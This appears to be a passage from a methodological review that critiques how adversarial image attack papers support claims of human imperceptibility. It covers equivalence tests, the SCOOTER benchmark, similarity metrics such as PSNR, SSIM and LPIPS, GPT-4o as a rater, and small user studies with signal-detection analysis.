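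Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which researchers want to show that carrying heavy boxes doesn't affect people's mood. Two groups of 15 people have average mood scores of 4.55 and 4.87, and the usual test gives p = 0.42, which the researchers might report as no difference in mood. But if a difference of half a point would matter, the result is inconclusive, because the 90% interval for the gap runs from −0.99 to 0.35 and so includes differences that large.

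With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the interval narrows to between −0.498 and −0.142. The equivalence test now barely succeeds, and the usual test also finds a significant difference. The two results are consistent because the groups do differ, but by less than the amount that matters.

To show that a gap is larger than the margin, researchers need a minimum effect test, in which the whole confidence interval must lie outside the margin. A failed equivalence test isn't enough, because the study may just have been too small.

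### Where the 0.2 margin comes from

Fazlija and colleagues based their margin on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between groups of observers. For each of the first three attacks, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants. The averages varied most in the study of SemAdv, an attack that shifts colours. Real photographs there had an average rating of 0.921 in the full sample and between 0.748 and 1.114 in the random groups. No group's average was more than 0.193 from that of the full sample, which suggested a margin of 0.2.

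This measures sampling noise and doesn't show how large a gap would matter. The textbook chapter suggests using just noticeable differences where possible. In one of its examples, researchers found that women's faces become slightly redder when they are fertile, but by too little for men to see. A just noticeable difference separates changes that could influence someone from changes that couldn't. Nobody has established an equivalent threshold for SCOOTER ratings.

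The margin also depends on how many people took part. The SemAdv study had 74 participants and the other two had 61 each, so groups of 50 drawn from the smaller studies overlapped more and varied less, with none more than about 0.15 from the full average. After a standard correction for this overlap, ratings of real photographs varied by almost the same amount in all three studies, with a standard error of 0.06 to 0.07 for a fresh sample of 50. A smaller first study would probably have led to a margin nearer 0.15.

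Moreover, the margin was derived from the first three experiments and then applied to them, so for those experiments it was not fixed in advance. But Lakens allows a margin based on what a study can reliably detect when there is no theoretical or practical reason for another, so 0.2 is defensible as a starting point. The choice would matter for an attack with a gap of 0.15 or 0.25, but no attack had a gap close to those values.

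### The results

The study covered three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step. 346 people gave 34,600 ratings, half of them for real photographs. Every altered image in the study had fooled the target network.

| Attack | What it does | Success against the network | Average rating, real | Average rating, altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
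| AdvPP | Regenerates the image with a diffusion model tuned to the original | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Redraws the image with a diffusion model | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | Shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Alters the image with a diffusion model, mostly at background edges | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions with a colourisation network | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
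| NCF | Recolours regions using typical colours from a photo collection | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

AdvPP is the attack by Zhang and colleagues, cAdv is by Bhattad and colleagues, and NCF stands for *Natural Color Fool*. On average, observers rated NCF's images between "probably modified" and "definitely modified". Even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the margin.

Bhattad and colleagues had described SemAdv's images as "easily distinguishable by human" observers. Observers did find those images easy to spot, but they found images from Bhattad and colleagues' own attack even easier.

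All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Fazlija and colleagues call this "statistically significant evidence pointing to the exact opposite" of what earlier papers had claimed. But as they explain elsewhere in the paper, a non-significant result doesn't prove the opposite of the claim being tested. This also applies to equivalence tests.

The conclusion is still correct because the gaps are so large, and the published p-values are enough to work out the result of the missing minimum effect test. For the upper limit, the equivalence test checks whether the gap is significantly below 0.2, and the minimum effect test checks whether it is significantly above 0.2. Both use the same t_U but opposite tails of the distribution, so their p-values add up to 1. The published equivalence p-value is 1.000 for all six attacks, so the minimum effect p-value must be about 0.0005 or less, which is strong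 evidence that each gap exceeds 0.2.

The study was also large enough for a truly imperceptible attack to pass. Ratings of real photographs had a standard deviation of about 1.3 across the experiments. If 50 people gave 2,500 ratings to real images and 2,500 to altered ones that looked just as real, each person's general level of suspicion would cancel out of the gap between the two average ratings. If the ratings were otherwise independent, the standard error of the gap would be 1.3 × √(2/2,500), or about 0.04. The 90% interval would then extend about 0.06 either side of the observed gap, which is small compared with the margin of 0.2. The interval would be wider for an attack with few successful images, because many of the ratings would be of the same pictures.

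### Success against people and against the network

The attacks that fooled the network most often also tended to be the easiest to see. Ranking the six attacks by success and by rating gap gives a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Fazlija and colleagues nevertheless conclude that success against the network is not correlated with imperceptibility.

They later tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which is designed to fool networks the attacker can't inspect while changing the image as little as possible. Its success rate (3.6%) and rating gap (1.01 points) were both the lowest of the seven. Including it raises the rank correlation to 0.82, and a correlation that strong would occur only about 3% of the time if there were no association. One team chose all seven attacks, so they aren't a random sample, but the results look more like a trade-off than an absence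 of correlation.

Each attack was judged only on the images where it succeeded, which complicates comparisons between them. AdvPP's ratings come from 241 images, while NCF had more than 2,700 successes. AdvPP may have succeeded mainly on photographs that needed little change, and NCF might also look better on those. A fairer comparison would use photographs on which both attacks succeeded.

The seventh attack also failed the equivalence test. Its two p-values imply a standard error of about 0.2, which puts the true gap between roughly 0.6 and 1.4. The result shows only that this attack, with these settings, didn't produce images that people are unable to distinguish from real ones, but Fazlija and colleagues take it as confirmation that even an attack optimised to work across networks "cannot" do so.

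### A difficult target

The target was a version of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. According to RobustBench, it was the most robust ResNet-50 for that budget. Fazlija and colleagues chose it so that attacks would have to go beyond the usual pixel limits. They also selected photographs that the network classified correctly with high confidence, usually the three easiest usable ones in each class, so that no attack would succeed just because the network was already wrong or unsure.

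SCOOTER tests attacks against a robust network on easy photographs. Both choices are sensible for a demanding benchmark, but they probably force attackers to make larger changes. The original papers mostly attacked ordinary networks. The SCOOTER results therefore show that these attacks are visible under the benchmark's conditions, but not how visible they are against a weaker target.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports a milder result for DiffAttack. Eight people looked at single images and called 57.0% of DiffAttack's images original, compared with 91.5% of clean ones. The hit rate was therefore 43% and the false-alarm rate 8.5%, for a d′ of about 1.2. Observers could tell the images apart but missed more than half of the altered ones, whereas SCOOTER's participants gave DiffAttack an average rating below "probably modified". The difference could be partly due to an easier target,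 the instructions or the small number of observers.

Fazlija and colleagues tested whether their images fooled only the robust network by showing them to four ordinary classifiers. Some of the attacks still worked well. ACA's images, for example, reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 98.9% to 26.6%. Images that fooled more of the four networks were not consistently easier or harder for people to spot, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. They argue from this that how real an image looks does not depend on the network under attack. However, all of these images were made against the robust network. An attack on an ordinary network might have succeeded with a much fainter change, and finding out would require generating new images and showing them to people.

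### The observers

SCOOTER's participants, like the students in the study by Liu and colleagues, were looking for signs of tampering. They had good colour vision, had just read about the signs of editing, knew that some of the pictures were fakes, and could earn a place on a leaderboard for accuracy. Strict screening is appropriate here, but the comprehension check also selects for skill at the task that the study measures.

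A follow-up suggests that this selection made little difference. In the cAdv experiment, Fazlija and colleagues also let seven people continue after they had identified only four of the six edited pictures. Including them reduced the gap from 2.59 to 2.54. The published averages imply a gap of about 2.1 for these seven alone, so people who narrowly failed the check still spotted the attack easily.

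Filtering out inattentive participants more strictly changed the average ratings by no more than about 0.04 points. Splitting participants by age, sex or time of day revealed no group that contradicted the overall finding. The sample was fairly young, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were the largest nationality. Screens and lighting varied, although participants were asked to turn their brightness up to full.

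Participants' ratings of real photographs also varied with the attack. They averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the experiments, but only 0.72 for ACA, 0.59 for AdvPP and 0.49 for the seventh attack. More convincing fakes evidently made people less sure about the real photographs. Participants in the ACA and AdvPP experiments also took longer, averaging about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. The average rating of altered images is therefore misleading by itself. It makes SemAdv look slightly more convincing than ACA, but ACA has the smaller gap between real and altered images.

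### What an average can hide

The definition compares averages over many images, so an attack could pass even if some of its images were obvious fakes. Suppose observers rated one in twenty altered images "definitely modified" but would have rated its original "definitely real", a difference of four points, and rated the rest exactly like real photographs. The average gap would be 4/20, or 0.2, just within the tolerance. A person checking a large collection of these images would soon find a fake.

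An attack can also fail the test as a whole even if some of its images don't look altered. AdvPP's average of −0.52 could mean that nearly all its images look slightly suspicious, or that 30% look as real as genuine photographs and the other 70% have an average rating of about −1, or "probably modified". In the second case, an attacker who needs only one convincing picture could choose from the 30%.

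Fazlija and colleagues have published the ratings for each image. The AdvPP images have about ten ratings each, enough to tell roughly which ones fooled people, but the NCF images have fewer than two each, too few to judge any single picture. The researchers also compared the human ratings with automated quality scores and with the judgments of GPT-4o, an AI model from OpenAI, and found that neither was a reliable substitute for human raters.

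## Similarity scores used in place of human observers

Testing one attack with SCOOTER costs about £215, while a computer can compare thousands of altered images with their originals for almost nothing. Many attack papers therefore report similarity scores instead of human judgments. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are especially common.

### How the scores work

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) depends on the mean squared error, or MSE, which is the average of the squared changes to the pixel values. For values between 0 and 1,

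PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher number means more similar images. Changing every value by 8/255 gives 30.07 decibels, and turning one black pixel of a CIFAR-10 image white gives 30.10, although the two changes look nothing alike. The MSE is the squared L2 length divided by the number of values, so PSNR is the L2 norm on another scale.

SSIM (structural similarity) compares matching small windows of the two images, a and b, and averages the results:

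SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂))

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance (a measure of contrast), and σₐ_b is the covariance, which is high when the two windows have the same pattern of light and dark. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the formula stable in dark or flat areas. Identical images score 1. Unlike PSNR, SSIM falls more when the same noise is added to a smooth area than to a textured one, and people also find noise easier to see on smooth surfaces. With the usual constants, random noise of plus or minus 8 steps lowers the score to about 0.63 in a nearly smooth window, where pixel values have a standard deviation of 5, but only to about 0.99 in a heavily textured window with a standard deviation of 50.

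LPIPS compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each image. At every position in a layer, the network produces a list of numbers, one for each feature it has learned to detect. The calculation scales each list to length 1, divides by the square root of the layer's width times its height, and joins the results from all the layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance between two images is then

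d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

and zero means no difference. Some versions also weight the features to fit human judgments of similarity. The version in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* does not. The choice of network matters too, since distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice those from ResNet-50, so an LPIPS value means little unless the paper names the network and version.

### A table of "imperceptibility metrics"

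Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, use all three scores as evidence that people cannot see their changes. For each pixel, their attack chooses whether to follow an L1, L2 or L-infinity attack (the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes). They write that an adversarial example has to look identical to the original, and that researchers commonly verify this with a suitable metric. Several tables are headed "Imperceptibility metrics", but the paper reports no test with observers.

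These are some of their results on CIFAR-10. Higher is better for PSNR and SSIM, and lower is better for LPIPS and the Wasserstein distance (also called the earth mover's distance).

| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, L1 | 30.98 | 0.958 | 0.0117 | 0.189 |
| AutoAttack, L-infinity | 30.75 | 0.954 | 0.0079 | 0.513 |
| AutoAttack, L2 | 40.89 | 0.995 | 0.0013 | 0.113 |
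| Projected gradient descent, L1 | 31.60 | 0.963 | 0.0073 | 0.165 |
| Multiple Perturbation Attack | 32.44 | 0.961 | 0.0074 | 0.380 |

Tran and colleagues describe the images from the L1 version of AutoAttack as "very obviously altered", with stray coloured pixels. Yet on three of the four similarity scores, those images are closer to the originals than images from the L-infinity version. They are further away only on LPIPS. Tran and colleagues also write that L1 attacks do worse than their own attack on almost every score. This is true of L1 AutoAttack, but L1 projected gradient descent does better than their attack on every score except PSNR.

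The PSNR of 40.89 gives no information beyond the perturbation budget. An L2 attack that uses its whole budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has a PSNR of 10 log₁₀(3,072 / 0.25), which is 40.89, whatever the change looks like. Tran and colleagues exclude Lp distances from the table because their attack mixes several norms, but they acknowledge in an appendix that PSNR is basically an L2 distance. In their ImageNet results, SSIM is close to 1 and LPIPS is close to 0 for every attack, and they write that "the numbers do not say much either".

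### The study behind LPIPS limits

A similarity score could stand in for human observers if someone had shown that it predicts their answers. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tested this for LPIPS in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw an ImageNet photograph and an altered copy for one second each, with a blank screen between them for a quarter of a second, and had to say whether the two images were the same or different. Zhang and colleagues had used the same procedure when they introduced LPIPS in 2018.

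Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgments of 2,800 image pairs, or five per pair. They tested seven attacks at three strengths each, doubling the limit from one strength to the next. Two of the attacks, PPGD and LPA, limit LPIPS instead of pixel changes. The table gives the share of pairs that workers called different. For pairs of identical images, the share was 4.1%.

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
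|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 steps) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG data | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Spatial warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The L-infinity row is useful evidence about ordinary budgets. At 4 steps, RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, workers reported a difference nearly three times as often as they did for identical pairs, but missed most of the changes. At 8 steps, they noticed well over a third. These figures apply to one-second glances, with a blank screen that removed the flicker that could have helped participants in the panda experiment. The figures may be too low, because some workers may have pressed "same" every time. Identical pairs expose workers who press "different" at random, but not those who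 always press "same". Pairs of obviously different images would have caught them, but the paper mentions none.

To test LPIPS, the researchers compared each attack's average LPIPS distance with the share of its image pairs that workers called different. With AlexNet, the correlation was 0.94 across noise, warping and recolouring attacks, a combination that no pixel norm handles well. Even LPIPS from an untrained network matched the workers' answers better than the L2 distance did.

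Some of that correlation comes from the study's design, however. Stronger versions of an attack are easier to see, so any score that rises with strength will correlate fairly well with the workers' answers. For example, a score that ignores the images and gives every attack 1 at its small limit, 2 at its medium limit and 4 at its large one has a correlation of 0.83 across the 21 percentages in the table. That figure is a little inflated, because Laidlaw and colleagues matched the limits so that attacks in the same column would be similarly visible. The 0.94 is probably slightly too high as well, because they chose AlexNet for having the highest correlation of the networks they tried on the same data.

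According to the paper's introduction, LPA reduced the most robust classifier's accuracy to 2.4% "while remaining imperceptible". The 2.4% figure is for the medium limit, where workers called 27% of LPA's pairs different, more than six times the rate for identical pairs.

### Weaker correlations in other studies

Liu and colleagues calculated 24 similarity scores for the images in their detection study. They averaged each score within each of the 23 attack settings, then calculated the rank correlation between those averages and how often students flagged images from each setting. In this table, a positive number means that students tended to flag an attack more often when its images scored as less similar to the originals.

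| Score | All attacks, original alongside | All attacks, other clean images | All attacks, no reference | Noise attacks, other clean images | Noise attacks, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| L-infinity | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

When students could see the original, all three similarity scores ranked the attacks fairly well, and the neural network did no better than PSNR. The correlations fell when the original was missing, but stayed high for the twelve noise attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest that some scores could replace a user study for noise attacks, provided the threshold is strict. They found only weak correlations within the patches and within the whole-picture transformations.

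L-infinity hardly correlated with detection of the noise attacks. This is partly because six of the twelve attacks used the same budget and so had nearly the same L-infinity value, which can't explain why some of them were more visible than others. The Carlini-Wagner attack also had a higher value than those six, yet it was one of the two hardest to detect when shown beside the originals.

Fazlija and colleagues found much worse agreement with observers for their six unrestricted attacks. They ranked the attacks on eight automated measures, gave the best attack on each measure five points and the worst none, and added up the points. NCF, which observers had rated the most obviously altered, came first with 31 points out of 40. AdvPP, the least obvious, came fifth with 17. The point totals and the gaps in observers' ratings have a rank correlation of about 0.75, so attacks with more points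 tended to look less real.

None of the eight measures was PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS. Seven compare the whole set of altered images with the set of real ones, for instance by measuring how far apart the two sets lie in a network's feature space. Such measures can depend on the number of images, and one of the seven, the Fréchet distance, tends to be larger for small sets. NCF, which had succeeded on more than 2,700 photographs, had the best Fréchet distance, and AdvPP, which had succeeded on only 241, had the worst. NCF's combined score may therefore have been better partly because NCF fooled the network so often.

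The researchers also tested 15 scores that compare each altered image with its original, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. For each attack, they calculated the rank correlation between each score and people's average ratings of the images.

| Attack | Best of the 15 scores | Its correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | TOPIQ | 0.46 |
| DiffAttack | TOPIQ | 0.27 |
| cAdv | PieAPP | 0.17 |
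| NCF | PSNR | 0.15 |
| ACA | TOPIQ | 0.14 |
| AdvPP | TOPIQ | 0.10 |

TOPIQ, an image-quality score, was the most consistent, but its correlation exceeded 0.3 for only one attack and was slightly negative for cAdv.

### Why the results disagree

The correlation of 0.94 is based on averages over many images, while the low correlations in the SCOOTER study are based on single images. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between observers and most of the differences between photographs, so a score can rank attacks well even if it poorly predicts which images from one attack people will notice. The attacks in the LPIPS study also ranged from nearly unnoticeable to obvious, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among images altered by one attack.

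Noisy ratings also limit how strongly any score can correlate with ratings of single images. NCF had fewer than two ratings per image, and AdvPP had about ten. If a fifth of the variation in individual ratings reflects real differences between images and the rest depends on who happened to be rating, even a perfect score would have a correlation of only about 0.55 with NCF's average ratings and about 0.85 with AdvPP's. Sparse ratings could therefore explain part of NCF's low correlation, but not why no score exceeded 0.10 on AdvPP.

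The studies also asked people different questions. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all measure how far an altered image is from the original, which is relevant when an observer compares the two. SCOOTER's participants instead judged whether a picture looked real by itself. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the Instagram filter was a larger change than the square patch by all three scores. Yet students who weren't shown the originals flagged nearly all the patched images and only about a third of the filtered ones.

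A score also becomes less reliable when an attack optimises against it. PPGD and LPA both search for images that fool a classifier within a given LPIPS limit. At the same limit of 0.5, workers noticed 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's. PPGD may not have used its whole allowance, which could account for some of the difference. But a search of this kind will favour changes that the score underrates, including some that people see easily. TrISec has a similar problem, because it adjusts its perturbation until SSIM reaches 0.99. Its high SSIM shows that the adjustment worked, but is no longer independent evidence of what people see.

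### GPT-4o as a judge

An AI model that interprets images might get around some of these problems, because it can rate a picture without comparing it to the original. Fazlija and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a prompt based on their instructions to participants and had it rate all 2,966 real photographs and 6,924 altered images, one at a time, on the same scale from −2 to +2. At June 2025 prices, rating 2,966 images cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a study with people.

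They counted a rating as correct if it was positive for a real image or negative for an altered one.

| Images | GPT-4o's accuracy | GPT-4o's average rating | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 96% | 1.81 | 0.59 to 1.03 |
| NCF | 95% | −1.50 | −1.69 |
| cAdv | 90% | −1.41 | −1.67 |
| SemAdv | 89% | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| DiffAttack | 89% | −1.51 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 61% | −0.63 | −1.16 |
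| AdvPP | 29% | 0.50 | −0.52 |

GPT-4o gave more than two-thirds of AdvPP's altered images a neutral or positive rating, while people on average thought the images looked modified. Someone who used GPT-4o to check individual images would miss most of those altered by AdvPP.

The 29% is only a hit rate, though, and sensitivity also depends on the false alarm rate. GPT-4o gave a neutral or negative rating to only about 4% of real photographs, so its d′ for AdvPP was at least 1.2. It could distinguish AdvPP's images from real photographs reasonably well but had a strong bias against calling any image modified. Its average ratings for the two differed by 1.31 points, compared with 1.11 for people.

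If Fazlija and colleagues had applied their margin of 0.2 to GPT-4o's average ratings, all six attacks would have fallen far outside it, as they did with people. The six gaps were also in a similar order for GPT-4o and people, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They recommend GPT-4o only as a rough first check, which seems right. A large gap is a good reason to doubt the claim made for an attack before paying for a human study. A small gap would be weak evidence for the claim, because AdvPP has shown that GPT-4o can accept images that people find suspicious. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may judge these images quite differently.

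### Comparison with ordinary edits

A similarity score is easier to interpret next to the scores of familiar changes. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi et al., August 2026) compares the scores of its altered images with those of two harmless edits: saving the picture again as a high-quality JPEG, and cropping it by two pixels and resizing it. The paper does not claim that changes within its budget of 8/255 are invisible.

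| Change | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Adversarial perturbation, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The perturbation's LPIPS of 0.067 is about eleven times the value for the JPEG and close to the value for the crop, though it might look negligible without those comparisons. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is about as large as a minor ordinary edit, but "not strictly imperceptible".

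Even this comparison doesn't show that the perturbation is as hard to see as the crop. Cropping and resizing a picture moves its edges slightly, which lowers SSIM sharply although hardly anyone would notice the change without the original. Noise with a better SSIM could still be easy to see on a clear sky. Researchers would have to show people all three kinds of change to compare how visible they are.

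The averages also hide large differences between images. LPIPS reached 0.385 for one altered image, more than five times the average for the crop, and the lowest SSIM was 0.666. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report these extremes alongside the averages.

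## Small user studies inside attack papers

Some researchers who propose an attack show its images to people, usually in a short experiment described in a paragraph or an appendix. This is more direct evidence than a similarity score, but the result depends heavily on which answers participants can give and what other images they see.

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, compared a standard attack with their own version, which limits its changes to the more detailed parts of a picture. Each of 35 participants saw 240 pairs of images for five seconds each and called them "identical" or "different". A third of the pairs were identical, a third showed an original beside a version altered by the standard attack, and a third showed an original beside a version altered by the new attack. Participants called the new attack's pairs identical more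 than half the time, much more often than the standard attack's pairs but significantly less often than the truly identical pairs, so they must have noticed some of the changes.

Göpfert and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their altered images "are not perceived as differing" from the originals. Half the answers is the wrong threshold, because people almost always recognised identical pairs as identical and would have judged altered pairs identical just as often if the attack were invisible. Their later phrase, "barely perceptible", fits the result better.

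Their statistics are sounder than their wording, because the tests used one average per person for each kind of pair instead of treating 8,400 clicks from 35 people as independent.

### Cautious observers at two budgets

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could spot images altered by M-Attack-V2, an attack that makes AI systems such as GPT-6 Astra describe the wrong picture. Participants saw 50 images in random order, 25 altered and 25 clean, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The researchers ran the test with pixel changes capped at 16 and at 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, and averaged the results over ten groups.

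They report that participants correctly labelled 98% of the clean images in the first case and 93.1% in the second. The false-alarm rates are what remains, and together with the hit rates they give d′:

| Budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 42.0% | 2.0% | 1.85 |
| 8 steps | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |

Zhao and colleagues point out that, at 16 steps, 58% of the altered images passed the check even though participants were looking for perturbations, but these participants hardly ever said "perturbed" unless they were sure. The students in the study by Liu and colleagues flagged 62.2% of altered images when they had clean examples for reference, but their d′, which measures how well they told altered images from clean ones, was only 1.46. The people who looked at M-Attack-V2 images flagged a far smaller share of the altered ones but had a higher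 d′.

If participants had been equally sensitive but favoured neither answer, they would have flagged about 82% of the altered images and 18% of the clean ones at 16 steps, and 67% and 33% at 8 steps. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, participants shown one altered and one clean image and forced to choose should pick the altered one about 90% of the time at 16 steps and 73% at 8.

The d′ of 1.85 is imprecise, because a false-alarm rate of 2% means that a typical participant flagged one clean image or none. It would be about 2.1 if the true rate were 1% and about 1.5 if it were 4%. Even the low end of that range suggests that participants could detect the perturbation. Perturbations at the smaller budget were harder to detect, but their d′ of 0.88 is still well above zero.

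Zhao and colleagues give the number of groups but not their sizes. The hit rate at 16 steps varied between groups by only 1.7 percentage points, while one person's score on 25 altered images would vary by about 10 points by chance. If every answer were independent, each group would need about 34 people to produce a spread that narrow. Fewer would be enough if everyone spotted the same altered images and nobody spotted the rest, which could be checked with individual results. In that case, an attacker could discard the conspicuous images, and the claim of imperceptibility would be stronger for the remaining ones.

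The study is well designed. Participants were told what to look for, saw as many clean images as altered ones, and saw no other attack that might have affected their judgment. The paper reports accuracy on clean images, so readers can calculate the sensitivity. But the result doesn't support the introduction's description of adversarial perturbations as "imperceptible to humans". The main success rates also come from the 16-step budget, the more visible of the two. The attack remains weak against the GPT-6 models at 4 steps, which the study did not test on people.

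### Twenty picks from forty altered images

In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images each, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16. They told participants that exactly half of the images were perturbed, although all 40 were, and asked them to select the 20 that looked most perturbed.

| Attack | Share selected |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% |
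| M-Attack-V2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 30% |

Everyone picked 20 of the 40 images, so these four rates have to average 50%, whether all four attacks left obvious noise or nobody could see any of them. The test can therefore rank the attacks, but it can't show how visible any of them is.

If the researchers had left out AnyAttack and asked for 15 picks from the other 30 images, the three remaining rates would have to average 50% instead of about 39%, even though the images were the same. The 32% for M-Attack-V2 is low largely because so many of the picks went to AnyAttack images, so it can't be compared with the 42% from the first test.

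As a ranking, the result is convincing at the top. Participants selected AnyAttack's images far more often than anyone else's, and a fixed number of picks prevents a suspicious person from flagging everything or a cautious one from flagging nothing. The bottom of the ranking is less certain. Zhao and colleagues conclude that M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 are equally hard to perceive, but ten people can't establish that. If the published margins are standard deviations between participants, and the two scores are unrelated, a 90% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 9 points. (The margins may be something else. Ten scores that are all multiples of 10% and average 84% must have a standard deviation of at least 4.9 points, but the margin for AnyAttack is 4.47.)

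If the instruction were true, this would be a test of detection. A person who picks 20 images from a set of 20 clean and 20 altered ones, and so finds a share h of the altered images, must also pick a share 1 − h of the clean ones, which gives d′ = 2z(h). d′ would be about 1.05 for someone who found 70% of the altered images and zero for someone who found 50%.

### An obvious attack in the same session

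Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, report the lowest detection rate of these studies. Their attack changes only a square covering 14% of the picture. They recruited 28 people with a background in machine learning, 82% of whom already knew about adversarial examples, and showed each of them 20 pairs of one clean and one altered image. Ten pairs came from IAP and ten from a cruder attack, MPGD, which may change each value inside the square by up to 16 steps. For each pair, participants could say that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked adversarial.

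The 28 participants identified the altered image in 94.5% of the MPGD pairs and 4.2% of the IAP pairs, or about 265 and 12 of the 280 answers per attack. Participants answered more than once, but the gap is so large that even counting each person only once would be enough to show that IAP's patches are much harder to notice than MPGD's.

The MPGD pairs also show that participants weren't just clicking "both look clean" without looking, which is a real strength.

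But those same pairs may have helped produce the 4.2%. Nearly everyone could see the changes in half of each session's pairs, so participants had good reason to think that adversarial images look like that. By comparison, a slight irregularity in an IAP image may not have seemed worth reporting. Dutta and Zhang accept that earlier pairs can influence later answers. A few participants said that both images in an IAP pair looked adversarial, which the researchers attributed to suspicion built up over repeated comparisons.

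Nobody has measured how large the contrast effect was here, but the M-Attack-V2 study offers a hint. Its participants flagged more than three times as many clean images when the perturbations were fainter, perhaps because they had lowered their standard for what counts as a perturbation. However, different people may have judged the two perturbation budgets. Dutta and Zhang could test for the effect by showing a new group only IAP pairs. If detection stayed near 4%, contrast would no longer be a serious objection.

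*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) partly controls for the effect that images in a session have on each other's ratings. Each participant rated the visible flaws in 100 images on a five-point scale. Of these, 25 were unaltered originals and 75 came from three attacks. A crude attack could still make a subtle one look better, but it would also affect the ratings of the originals, so each attack can be compared with a baseline from the same session. All participants used the same monitor in the same room and saw each image for two seconds.

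The "both look clean" option makes the 4.2% even harder to interpret. People who see no difference score zero if they choose that option but are right half the time if they guess a side, so the score depends partly on how willing they are to guess and has no fixed chance level.

It would also help to know how often participants picked the wrong side. The 12 correct answers look like guesses if participants were wrong about as often as they were right, but if they were wrong only once, they did see something in about 4% of the pairs. Another useful number is how well people do when they have to pick a side after saying that both images look clean. In the experiment by Nartker and colleagues, people who denied noticing the red line still beat chance when they had to pick a side. A similar result here would mean that IAP's changes are hard to notice but not invisible.

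*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gives participants a "Cannot tell" button when asking them to recognise what a heavily altered image shows. The researchers argue that without the button, lucky guesses would pass for recognition, which would exaggerate how much people can still see. But in a test of invisibility, letting people decline to answer makes them seem to see less than they do, which favours the attacker's claim. A study can use both approaches well by first asking participants whether they see a difference and then making them choose a side even if they don't.

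### Three answers and two chance levels

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, aim to protect personal photographs by adding perturbations that spoil them as training material for image generators. They showed 26 volunteers original and altered images side by side, with 30 pairs for each of three perturbation budgets, and collected 780 judgments per budget. Volunteers were asked "Which image is perturbed?" and could choose the first, the second, or that both were the same.

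The volunteers were right 88.3% of the time with perturbations at 16/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 35% at 4/255. Xu and colleagues call 35% identical to random chance for a three-choice task, and conclude that perturbations at 4/255 are indistinguishable in practice.

Chance is one in three only if people who see no difference choose evenly among the three answers. They have no reason to do that, since one of the answers is that the images are the same. Suppose people notice the change in a share p of the pairs, and in the rest they guess a side with probability s and otherwise answer "same". Then

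share correct = p + (1 − p) × s/2

The same accuracy can therefore mean very different things:

| Budget | Share correct | Noticed, if the rest always say "same" | Noticed, if the rest guess evenly among three answers | Noticed, if the rest always guess a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 88.3% | 88% | 82% | 77% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 61% | 41% | 22% |
| 4/255 | 35.0% | 35% | 2.5% | impossible |

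(The last entry is impossible because people who always guessed a side would be right at least half the time.)

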